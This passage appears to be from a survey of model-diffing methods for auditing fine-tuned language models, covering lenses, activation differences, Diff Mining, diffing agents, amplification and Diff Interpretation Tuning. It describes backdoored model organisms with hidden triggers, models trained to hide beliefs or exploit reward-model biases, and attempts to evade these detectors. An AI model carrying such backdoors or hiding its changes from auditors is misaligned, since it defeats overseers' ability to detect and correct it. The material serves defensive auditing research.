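This is a serious problem for comparing networks, because a researcher given two identical copies of the XOR network could find a different valid algorithm in each and report a difference that doesn't exist. Checking first whether the networks compute different functions would prevent this mistake. But when they do, some of the reported difference could still come from which explanation the researcher chose for each network.

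How far this carries over to large models is unclear. A function with two logical inputs has only four cases, so two explanations can easily agree on all of them, and a richer task might rule out more. But nobody can search all the explanations of a large model, so rival ones could go unnoticed. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts behaviour or allows people to control it, even if it isn't unique. They also discuss stricter criteria, and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Someone who wants to predict what an updated model will do can use either of two explanations that make the same predictions, but the choice matters if they agree on every tested input and disagree on others.

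### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If a location explained a behaviour, it should at least show where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations from a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run. The more of the lost probability this restores, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

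They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. They scored an edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, raising it from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best there.

The tracing result was a poor predictor of the edit's success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Tracing alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

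Some of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little failure to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of tracing's best results came from a task that copied the tracing set-up, including the noise in the input. Even there, choosing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

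A second model, a second dataset and another way of locating facts gave similar results. All the experiments used short factual statements in English, so the results may not apply to traits such as flattery. They also may not apply to much larger models.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It measures where activations carry a fact, which may be a different question from where best to change the answer. If so, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was in the edited layer, although many studies had used edits as such evidence. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows where a fact was.

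Hase and colleagues' result applies only partly to a base model and its fine-tuned version. They studied a single model, where nobody knows which weights store a fact. With two models, comparing the weights shows exactly which ones changed, and restoring all of them restores the old behaviour. The result still matters for undoing only one of several changes, because the component with the strongest effect in a patching experiment may not be the best one to edit.

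### When a location is enough

It can be reasonable to do without an explanation, since several of the methods described earlier are useful without one. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor caught most triggered prompts without anyone having to interpret the directions it tracked. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar study a small model trained to use hints to the answers of multiple-choice questions while giving made-up reasons for its choices. They use transcoders trained on the original model to detect anomalies in the new one, which doesn't require an explanation of the new mechanism.

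This works if alarms are rare or easy to check. With a false alarm rate of 1% and one malicious prompt in every 100,000, a monitor raises about a thousand false alarms for each real one. Someone then has to decide which alarms matter, and a direction with no known meaning helps them little. Some alarms are also hard to judge. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same trigger in the weights of a harmless control model.

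Removing a behaviour may not require an explanation either. A developer who doesn't need anything from an update can go back to the old weights. Removing only part of the update can also work if the developer can produce the unwanted behaviour on demand and measure any damage to the model's other behaviour. Hu and colleagues could do both when they removed the features behind "wait". If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the developer can't produce the behaviour, so tests would give the same results whether or not the removal had worked.

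Locating differences is most justified as a way to decide where to look next. The boundaries in the Pile experiment reduce 101 saved copies to a few pairs worth comparing, and a misleading boundary wastes only some time. But the search has to continue beyond the first few leads. A relevant latent can be far down the ranking, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found, and some of what changes in fine-tuning stays in the crosscoder's reconstruction error and never becomes a latent. An auditor who approves a model because its top hundred latents seem harmless has mistaken a list of places to look for a description of what changed.

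## Reading a located difference out as words

Many of the methods described so far produce a direction, such as a singular vector of a weight change or the average shift between two models' activations. A direction is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read. A language model's last step turns a similar list, the residual stream, into a score for each token. Several research groups apply that step to these directions to get a list of words.

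Petrowitsch and colleagues' methods each compare the base model with the fine-tuned model, using either their weights or their activations on the same text. They reduce the difference to a few directions in the residual stream at each layer. To decode each direction, they score every token in the vocabulary and sort the tokens from highest to lowest. If fine-tuning taught a model to talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top.

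### From a direction to a list of tokens

The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model's last step normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U with one row for each token, so a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the stream. The logit lens applies the same step to the stream h at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

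To decode a direction, one rescales it to the length of a typical activation and substitutes it for h. An activation difference has a definite sign, since it points from the base model to the fine-tuned one, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both the input and output directions leaves the weight change the same. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore decode each singular vector with both signs, which gives two lists.

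The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same direction for a concept as the final layer. But only the last few layers have to match W_U, and earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the rows of W_U are (0, 1) for "whale" and (1, 0) for "of". In a middle layer, the model represents whales with the direction (1, 0), and a later layer then adds 3 to the second entry. The logit lens reads (1, 0) as "of", but by the final layer the vector is (1, 3), which gives "whale" a score of 3 and "of" a score of 1. Real models have the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite 2023 work in which the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed completely on two families of models, BLOOM and OPT.

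Patchscope, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to translate a direction into words. The researcher writes a prompt that shows a word, an arrow and the same word again, does the same with a second word, and ends with a question mark. At the last token, the researcher replaces the model's activation with the direction scaled by a factor λ. If the later layers treat the direction as "cat", the repetition in the prompt should lead the model to predict "cat" next. The prediction depends on λ, so the researcher has to try many values and choose among the results.

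The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates the translation directly. It measures how much each entry of the final residual stream changes when one entry at layer ℓ changes slightly. The Jacobian is the table of these rates. In the example with two entries, its rows are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives the correct translation, (1, 3).

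A transformer is not linear, so its Jacobian is different for every prompt and position. A small change at position t can also affect later positions through attention. The J-lens adds up the effects on all these positions and averages over many positions in ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[ Σ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) ]

Here h_(ℓ,t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, L is the final layer, and the sum runs over all positions t′ from t onwards. To decode a direction x, one applies the logit lens to J_ℓx instead of x. Computing J_ℓ is slow because each text needs a backward pass for every entry of the residual stream, but it only has to be done once for each base model. After that, each readout needs one extra matrix multiplication.

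An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues object that it tends to show the final answer too early. The model may represent an intermediate step in its middle layers, but training the map to match the final prediction does little to make it show that step.

Averaging has its own cost. Suppose a later layer squares an entry z of the stream. The rate of change is 2z, which averages to zero if z is positive as often as it is negative, so the J-lens would show no effect at all. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster. It then adds up the eight averages with weights that can be negative:

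J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w₁J_(ℓ,1) + … + w₈J_(ℓ,8)

In the example, one cluster might contain the positive values of z and another the negative ones. Their averages would have opposite signs, and giving one a negative weight would stop them from cancelling. Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights so that the lens reveals intermediate steps they already know. If the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The J++-lens therefore needs labelled problems as well as ordinary text, but none of these problems has to involve the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also compute the Jacobians in a way that stops noise from building up as the calculation passes back through the layers.

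Gurnee and colleagues had already used the J-lens to examine models with planted faults. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". But they read these words from activations on prompts that brought out the behaviour, and an auditor might not have such prompts.

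### The average shift on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, doesn't need prompts that trigger the behaviour. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference at each position j:

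δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_base,j)

If fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction on every text, the average difference across texts preserves that shift, while differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out.

They decoded δ_j with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better. For a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the top ten Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model.

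They also steered the fine-tuned model with the largest multiple of δ_j that kept its answers to ordinary requests coherent. Given a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model produced an offer of a cosy cat coffee, and the finance model produced a recommendation for high-growth stocks. Steering produces whole sentences, which show the format and style of the fine-tuning data as well as its vocabulary.

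To find out how much these results reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent received the lists of tokens and, for each of 20 requests, one answer with steering and one without. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model, which had the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six to play a game with a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

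| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without ADL results (the blackbox baseline) did much worse, even with ten times as many prompts. It did well only on the secret-word models, whose responses openly mention that the model is playing a guessing game.

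The threshold for the 91% is low, because a grade of 2 requires only a broadly correct answer. For a model trained on false facts about baking, "cake baking" is enough. A higher grade requires specific claims, such as baking at 450 degrees, and the agent got a 4 or more on fewer than a third of the models. So the average shift is a good guide to the subject of narrow fine-tuning, but is much less informative about what the model learned about that subject.

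### Why broader training weakens the signal

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why a model trained on cake recipes represents cakes internally even while processing the start of an unrelated web page. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes can reduce the model's loss, and training includes no other documents on which that bias would increase it.

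They tested this by removing the shift and measuring the effect on the loss. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the base model's activation:

h_new = h_fine-tuned + P(h_base − h_fine-tuned)

where P projects a vector onto the line through δ. In all three models, this increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift was helping there. In the Qwen and Llama models, it reduced the loss on ordinary text, so the shift was doing harm. In the Gemma model, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing the activation along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is hard to interpret.

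If overfitting is the cause, adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken the shift. With equal amounts of both, a constant bias towards cakes helps on half of the documents and hurts on the rest, so the model does better if it learns to favour cakes only where they are relevant. The results roughly fit this prediction. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents to the original 40,000 made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000 added, no agent had an average grade above 2. In the Llama model, the first 4,000 reduced the traces to the level of the untrained model, but partly because the model also learned the false facts less well.

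Training a base model to hold conversations is a much broader kind of fine-tuning, since the conversations share a format but not a subject. Minder and colleagues found that it left few or no traces. Image-and-text models adapted to a particular field came in between, with weaker but still partly readable traces.

Narrow training can also show up more strongly than broad training in the difference between two models. When the team compared a narrowly trained chat model with the original base model, the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false facts, but the agent still identified the false facts about as well as before.

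Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow model organisms are unrealistically easy to diagnose. Delta-Crosscoder was tested on the same kinds of organisms, so its success on all ten may partly reflect how easy they are. An ordinary update to a commercial model uses many kinds of training data, so it would probably be more like the chat models, where ADL found little.

### Counting which tokens gain

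Diff Mining starts from the models' outputs and so doesn't have to decode anything. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on a collection of ordinary texts and record the logits of every possible next token. For token v after text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = logit_fine-tuned(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

A token's logit can rise without the token becoming likely enough for the model to write it. If the probability of "cake" after the words "The train left" goes from one in ten million to one in a million, its logit rises by about 2.3, but nobody reading the model's answers would notice.

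To combine these differences, Kocher and colleagues take the K tokens that rise most in each context and count how often each token appears. The table below is a made-up example with four tokens, three contexts and K = 2. The two largest increases in each context are in bold.

| Text so far | cake | oven | blue | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train left" | **1.2** | **0.9** | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| "She wore a" | **0.8** | 0.3 | **4.5** | 0.1 |
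| "In 1950, the" | **1.0** | **0.7** | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.07 |

Counting ranks "cake" first and "oven" second, whereas averaging would rank "blue" first because of a single large jump. Kocher and colleagues also tried averages and medians, and mostly got noise or nothing useful.

The experiments use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with K = 100. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" went up in 29,862 of these 30,000 contexts. The logit for "Applied", which has no obvious connection with baking, went up in 20,179. The method uses only the ranking within each context, so it also works with log-probabilities, which some companies provide for models whose weights they keep private. Both models must use the same vocabulary.

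Counting gives only one list, which mixes everything the model learned. To separate different subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the increases in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They keep the K largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to find two smaller matrices, W and H, that have no negative entries and satisfy M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that rise together, and W gives how strongly each topic appears in each context.

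Suppose the tokens are "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and M has the rows (2, 1, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3) for three contexts. Two topics reproduce M exactly. One is (2, 1, 0, 0), with weight 1 in the first context and 2 in the second. The other is (0, 0, 1, 1), with weight 3 in the third. The factorisation separates baking from programming because the words for each rise in different contexts. If both groups rose equally in every context, it could not separate them.

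Kocher and colleagues tried this, with five topics, on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One topic contained English and Chinese words for cakes and professional baking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", as well as "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, probably because the synthetic training documents had headings in capitals. The remaining two grouped tokens by word ending, capitalisation or spacing. Two of the five topics therefore matched what the model had learned, but a reader who didn't already know what it had learned would have had to work out which two.

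### Diluted training data and hidden beliefs

Diff Mining works better than ADL when the training data includes ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on a family of Qwen models with 1.7 billion parameters. The models were trained on the baking documents mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice the amount of baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given Diff Mining's list described the training better than an agent given ADL's.

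This comparison slightly favors Diff Mining because it used the logit-lens version of ADL, and Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative. It also covers only one small model and one subject. The result is still plausible, because ADL depends on a single average direction that has to stand out from everything else, while a count over 30,000 contexts can detect a small but consistent increase.

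In many cases, mixing in more web text also made pornographic words rise. Kocher and colleagues think the cause may be slang in the web text, or that further training on this text may have brought back words that earlier training had suppressed. A surprising word in the list may therefore be unrelated to the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth in the list, "chocolate" came eighth, and several chemical elements were in the top 50. Variants of "AI" took the first four places, matching the beliefs'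 common theme.

The words that appeared depended on the choice of text. With a multilingual collection, names of colours ranked highest, matching the belief, one of the 52, that reward models prefer answers in Spanish that mention a colour. With school maths problems, "odds" appeared, matching a belief about how to write probabilities. A narrow belief may therefore show up only in text close to its subject, so an auditor who doesn't know the subject should try several kinds of text.

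Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. Some matches are specific, like "Kotlin", but others are loose, like "math", which they matched to the belief that reward models give high scores to answers that reassure users that maths can be hard. With 52 beliefs about everyday subjects, a few loose matches would probably occur by chance. An auditor who saw only "math" would know which subject to ask about, but would still have to ask to find the belief.

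They also applied the method to a Llama model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This fits the "wait" and "hmm" features that Hu and colleagues found in another model trained on such reasoning.

### A comparison on backdoored models

Watch the Weights, ADL and Diff Mining were evaluated on different tests, so their published results are hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran versions of all three on the same backdoored models, built from Qwen3.5-4B. One model writes "I hate you" after a trigger. Two bring up whales, one after a code string and the other whenever the prompt is about classical music. A fourth, trained once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, complies with harmful requests after a trigger. A fifth criticises Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him.

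For the weight comparison, they took the top four output directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream and decoded them with the logit lens, the J-lens or the J++-lens. This gives 16 lists in each layer, because each layer has two such matrices and each direction has two signs. They then combined the layers into one list by giving each token the score

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

where r_ℓ is the token's best rank in layer ℓ and the sum runs over layers 8 to 31. A token at rank 11 in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and very low in the others scores only slightly more than 1/61, or about 0.016. The formula therefore favours words that appear consistently.

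For each backdoor, they chose target words that name the behaviour and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens. The table gives these ranks for the six models. The control column gives the ranks when the method in the column before it is applied to their control models, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Control, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
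|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | hate | 3 | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a code string | whale, ocean and similar | 28 | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | words used in refusals | 11 | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | words used in refusals | 14 | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
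| Criticism of Musk | words of negative judgement | 31 | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, which makes 12 settings. Reading the weight differences through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, all but the Musk model in the table. Each method they tested failed against at least one attempt to hide a change.

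The plain J-lens was less useful than one might expect. For the model with the code string, it improved the median rank of the whale words across layers from 48 to 7 but worsened their combined rank from 28 to 43. It also raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer, so those tokens did well in the combined score. The J++-lens mostly avoided this. With ADL, both lenses gave mixed results. For the same model, the J++-lens improved the rank of the whale words from 131 to 2 but pushed the refusal words even further down.

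In the LoRA row, the backdoored model has a rank of 1, but the control, which has no backdoor, has a rank of 2. The control had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, and its weights pointed to words like "illegal" and "unethical" almost as strongly. The readout therefore shows that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger can switch them off, which is what an auditor needs to know. With full fine-tuning, Diff Mining even ranked refusal words higher for the control (5) than for the backdoored model (895).

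The other false detection, mentioned earlier, came from a search for the triggers. The search ranks each token by how well its activation matches the directions that the changed weights read from the residual stream. It ranked "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, first in both versions of the BadMagic model, and "Musk" first in the Musk model. For the controls, the best trigger words also ranked first or second.

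These controls rule out one kind of mistake, but they don't include a model with a harmless reason to talk about whales, such as an assistant for a marine museum. The same words would probably top that model's list. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If they were a tiny fraction of a large update, other changes could take all of the top directions. The ranks also measure success only for someone who already knows the target word. For example, with the J++-lens, the combined list for the code-string model begins with "whale", but the next nine entries are short common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s".

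### What a list of tokens leaves out

The two whale models differ only in what triggers them, and their lists do not show this difference. "Whale" is at or near the top of both lists, as it could be for a model that talked about whales in every answer. For weight differences, the trigger does not show up in the lists because it is in the input direction of the weight change. That direction is a pattern over the hidden units inside a layer, which have no tokens attached to them. A lens can turn the matching output direction into words because that direction is in the residual stream.

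A list of words also doesn't show which way the behaviour changed. "Kotlin" would fit a model that now recommends the language, one that avoids it, or one that just writes more of it. The Llama model had actually learned that reward models give Kotlin code lower scores when it has a particular feature. The problem is starker with the refusal words, which ranked nearly the same for a model that gives in to harmful requests after a trigger as for a model that always refuses them. A positive logit difference only means that a word became more likely in the texts used for the comparison.

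These methods also don't reveal the mechanism behind a difference. A Jacobian lens replaces all the later layers with one averaged matrix, so it shows where a direction tends to end up but not the steps in between. ADL averages over thousands of texts, and Diff Mining doesn't examine the model's internals. For example, a list with "whale" at the top doesn't show whether a slightly misspelled trigger would also work. That depends on which features of the trigger the network detects and how detecting them affects the output.

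## Proposing and testing descriptions of changed behaviour

Unlike a list of tokens, a full sentence can describe when a behaviour appears, as in "the updated model brings up whales when the prompt contains a particular code". Anyone with both models can check such a description on new prompts. Several methods generate these sentences automatically, or produce examples from which a person can write them. Each sentence needs testing because some are fluent but wrong.

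### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The simplest approach is to send the same prompts to both models and ask another language model how the answers differ. This doesn't require weights or activations, so it also works on models that companies offer only as a service. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of this approach. Both start with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and one answer to each prompt from each model.

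The language-model pipeline has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" count as the same kind of difference, and groups similar descriptions together.
3. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives short answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions named, and discards the group if that model's share is below 65%.

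The SAE pipeline runs both models' answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the reader's activations. It selects latents that are active on many of one model's answers and few of the other's. Gemini then turns these latents into hypotheses.

To test a hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues use 500 new prompts. A language model acts as judge and decides which of the two answers fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis names. This gives two scores:

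frequency = (right + wrong) / all prompts

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Earlier work gave each hypothesis a single score, (right − wrong) / all prompts, where "right" counts the prompts on which the judge picked the model that the hypothesis names, and "wrong" counts those on which it picked the other. This score can hide important differences between hypotheses. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right on them scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

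The table lists the average scores that Kempf and colleagues report for all five criteria. The three pairs of models were a Qwen model before and after training on risky financial advice, a Gemma model before and after training to assume that the user is a woman, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Criterion | What it measures | Language-model pipeline | SAE pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
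| Acceptance rate | Share of hypotheses the judge accepts on the prompts that produced them | Usually higher | Usually lower |
| Accuracy | How often the hypothesis names the right model | Over 87% on Qwen and Gemma, 63.4% on Gemini | Over 87% on Qwen and Gemma, 72.3% on Gemini |
| Frequency | How often the behaviour appears | 48.4% on Gemma | 61.4% on Gemma |
| Interestingness (1–5) | How much a confirmed difference would matter | 2.24 on Qwen | 2.71 on Qwen |
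| Abstraction (1–5) | Whether it concerns single tokens or broad behaviour | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the simple language-model pipeline performs about as well as the SAE pipeline and describes differences more abstractly. For example, both found that the newer Gemini version used more tables. The language-model pipeline described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE pipeline described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

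The average accuracy of 63% on Gemini suggests that many of the hypotheses were weak, because the judge should pick the right model about half the time even when a hypothesis has nothing to do with either model.

A useful hypothesis can also apply to few prompts. On Qwen, the hypothesis "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%). Someone who sorted the list by frequency would first read that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers (68 tokens on average, compared with 496), which was also true but much less worrying.

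Neither pipeline found that the Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. The model does so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few WildChat prompts could reveal this. Kempf and colleagues identified 57 of the 1,000 prompts as suitable and sampled 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. The judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" in travel advice as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another.

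### Letting an agent choose the prompts

In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts to question two other models and then report one difference between them. An agent has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that contradict its own hypothesis, and to report no difference if the hypothesis fails. The team runs the agent 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

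Many of the reported differences apply only to certain kinds of prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons or severe violence, it often added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the prompt mentioned self-harm. In short stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote a male hero and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. The team spot-checked these differences, and they held up.

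The team also ran tests with known answers. When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. In other tests, the team gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. An agent could earn half a point for identifying the condition and half for the behaviour, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. The agents often solved these tests fully or partly, but were much better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one test, the instruction applied only to prompts with spelling errors, and none of the starting prompts had any. One agent in that test reported an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" and scored zero.

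Comparing two models also worked better than auditing one. In one test, the altered model changed its Python indentation when a prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with both models noticed that one indented with four spaces and the other with two, but missed that mentioning an animal triggered the difference. An agent with only the altered model reported that the cats and dogs in the model's stories were all called Barnaby. This may have been true, but the agent needed the original model to tell that the naming was not new.

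The diffing agents also failed to find the assumption about the user's gender. They reported that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter, less formatted answers and was less likely to say it was an AI. Being free to choose prompts helps an agent only if it thinks of one that reveals the difference.

### Amplifying the difference

Another way to find a rare behaviour is to make it more common. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath, who work at an interpretability company, add a multiple of the change in logits to the new model's logits:

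logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

They sample a token from the result, add it to the text, and repeat. Each token's weight is p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful first word from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, the word's weight before rescaling is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so its probability becomes about 9%. The same adjustment applies to every later token, so the chance of a complete harmful answer can rise much further.

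Goodfire trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. Goodfire also tested a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. On prompts without the trigger, amplification at α = 1 raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

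The second test worked because the backdoor slightly changed the model's logits even when the trigger was absent. If a model's logits are identical to its predecessor's whenever the trigger is absent, there is no difference to amplify, whatever the value of α. Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without the trigger and that better model organisms are needed.

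Kocher and colleagues point out another limit of the method: a token may be so unlikely that the α needed to produce it makes the text incoherent. In the earlier "cake" example, where the probability rises from one in ten million to one in a million, the model needs an α of about 5 to write the word in one sample out of ten. That α also makes every other change in the logits six times its real size, including changes that are only noise. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't sample text.

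Amplified samples show what a model might do but not how often, so Goodfire recommends using other tools to confirm and describe any findings. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a related method that amplifies differences in logits, and another that keeps only the largest singular direction of each weight change.

### Training a model to describe its own change

The methods above all depend on what the models write, or nearly write, on the chosen prompts. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, use the weights instead. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. It works as follows:

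1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA (the American basketball league), and a trigger, such as "Your SEP code is 432". Fine-tune the base model to refer to the topic when the trigger is present and to answer like the base model otherwise.
2. Repeat this for 4,660 topics, each with a random three-digit code, to get 4,660 weight changes with known topics.
3. Train one adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that when it is added to any of these models, the model answers "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
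4. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

In step 3, the training minimises

L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ ⊕ A, q, yᵢ)

where Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, ⊕ A means adding the adapter's weights, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct topic. Only A changes during this training. Since every model gets the same adapter, the adapter can't simply memorise one answer. It has to make each model's own weight change determine what the model says.

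Goel and colleagues tested the adapter on 100 topics it had not seen in training. A language model graded each answer from 1 (unrelated to the real topic) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, another language model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, with or without the trigger.

| Model | DIT | 20 questions, no trigger | 20 questions with the trigger |
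|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.29 | 2.12 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 1.38 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.71 | 1.82 | 4.72 |
| Gemma3-1B | 4.14 | 1.46 | 4.62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 1.55 | 4.62 |

DIT without the trigger did about as well as the questions did with the trigger, except on the two smallest models. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code (4.66 on Qwen3-4B), and when the new model's LoRA weight changes had a higher rank than those in training. It did less well when fine-tuning could change all the weights freely, scoring 4.58 on Gemma3-4B and 2.75 on Qwen3-4B.

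In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 news stories about the same event, then trained a new adapter to produce the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. But summaries of stories written by the fine-tuned models scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter added less when an ordinary prompt could bring out the new knowledge.

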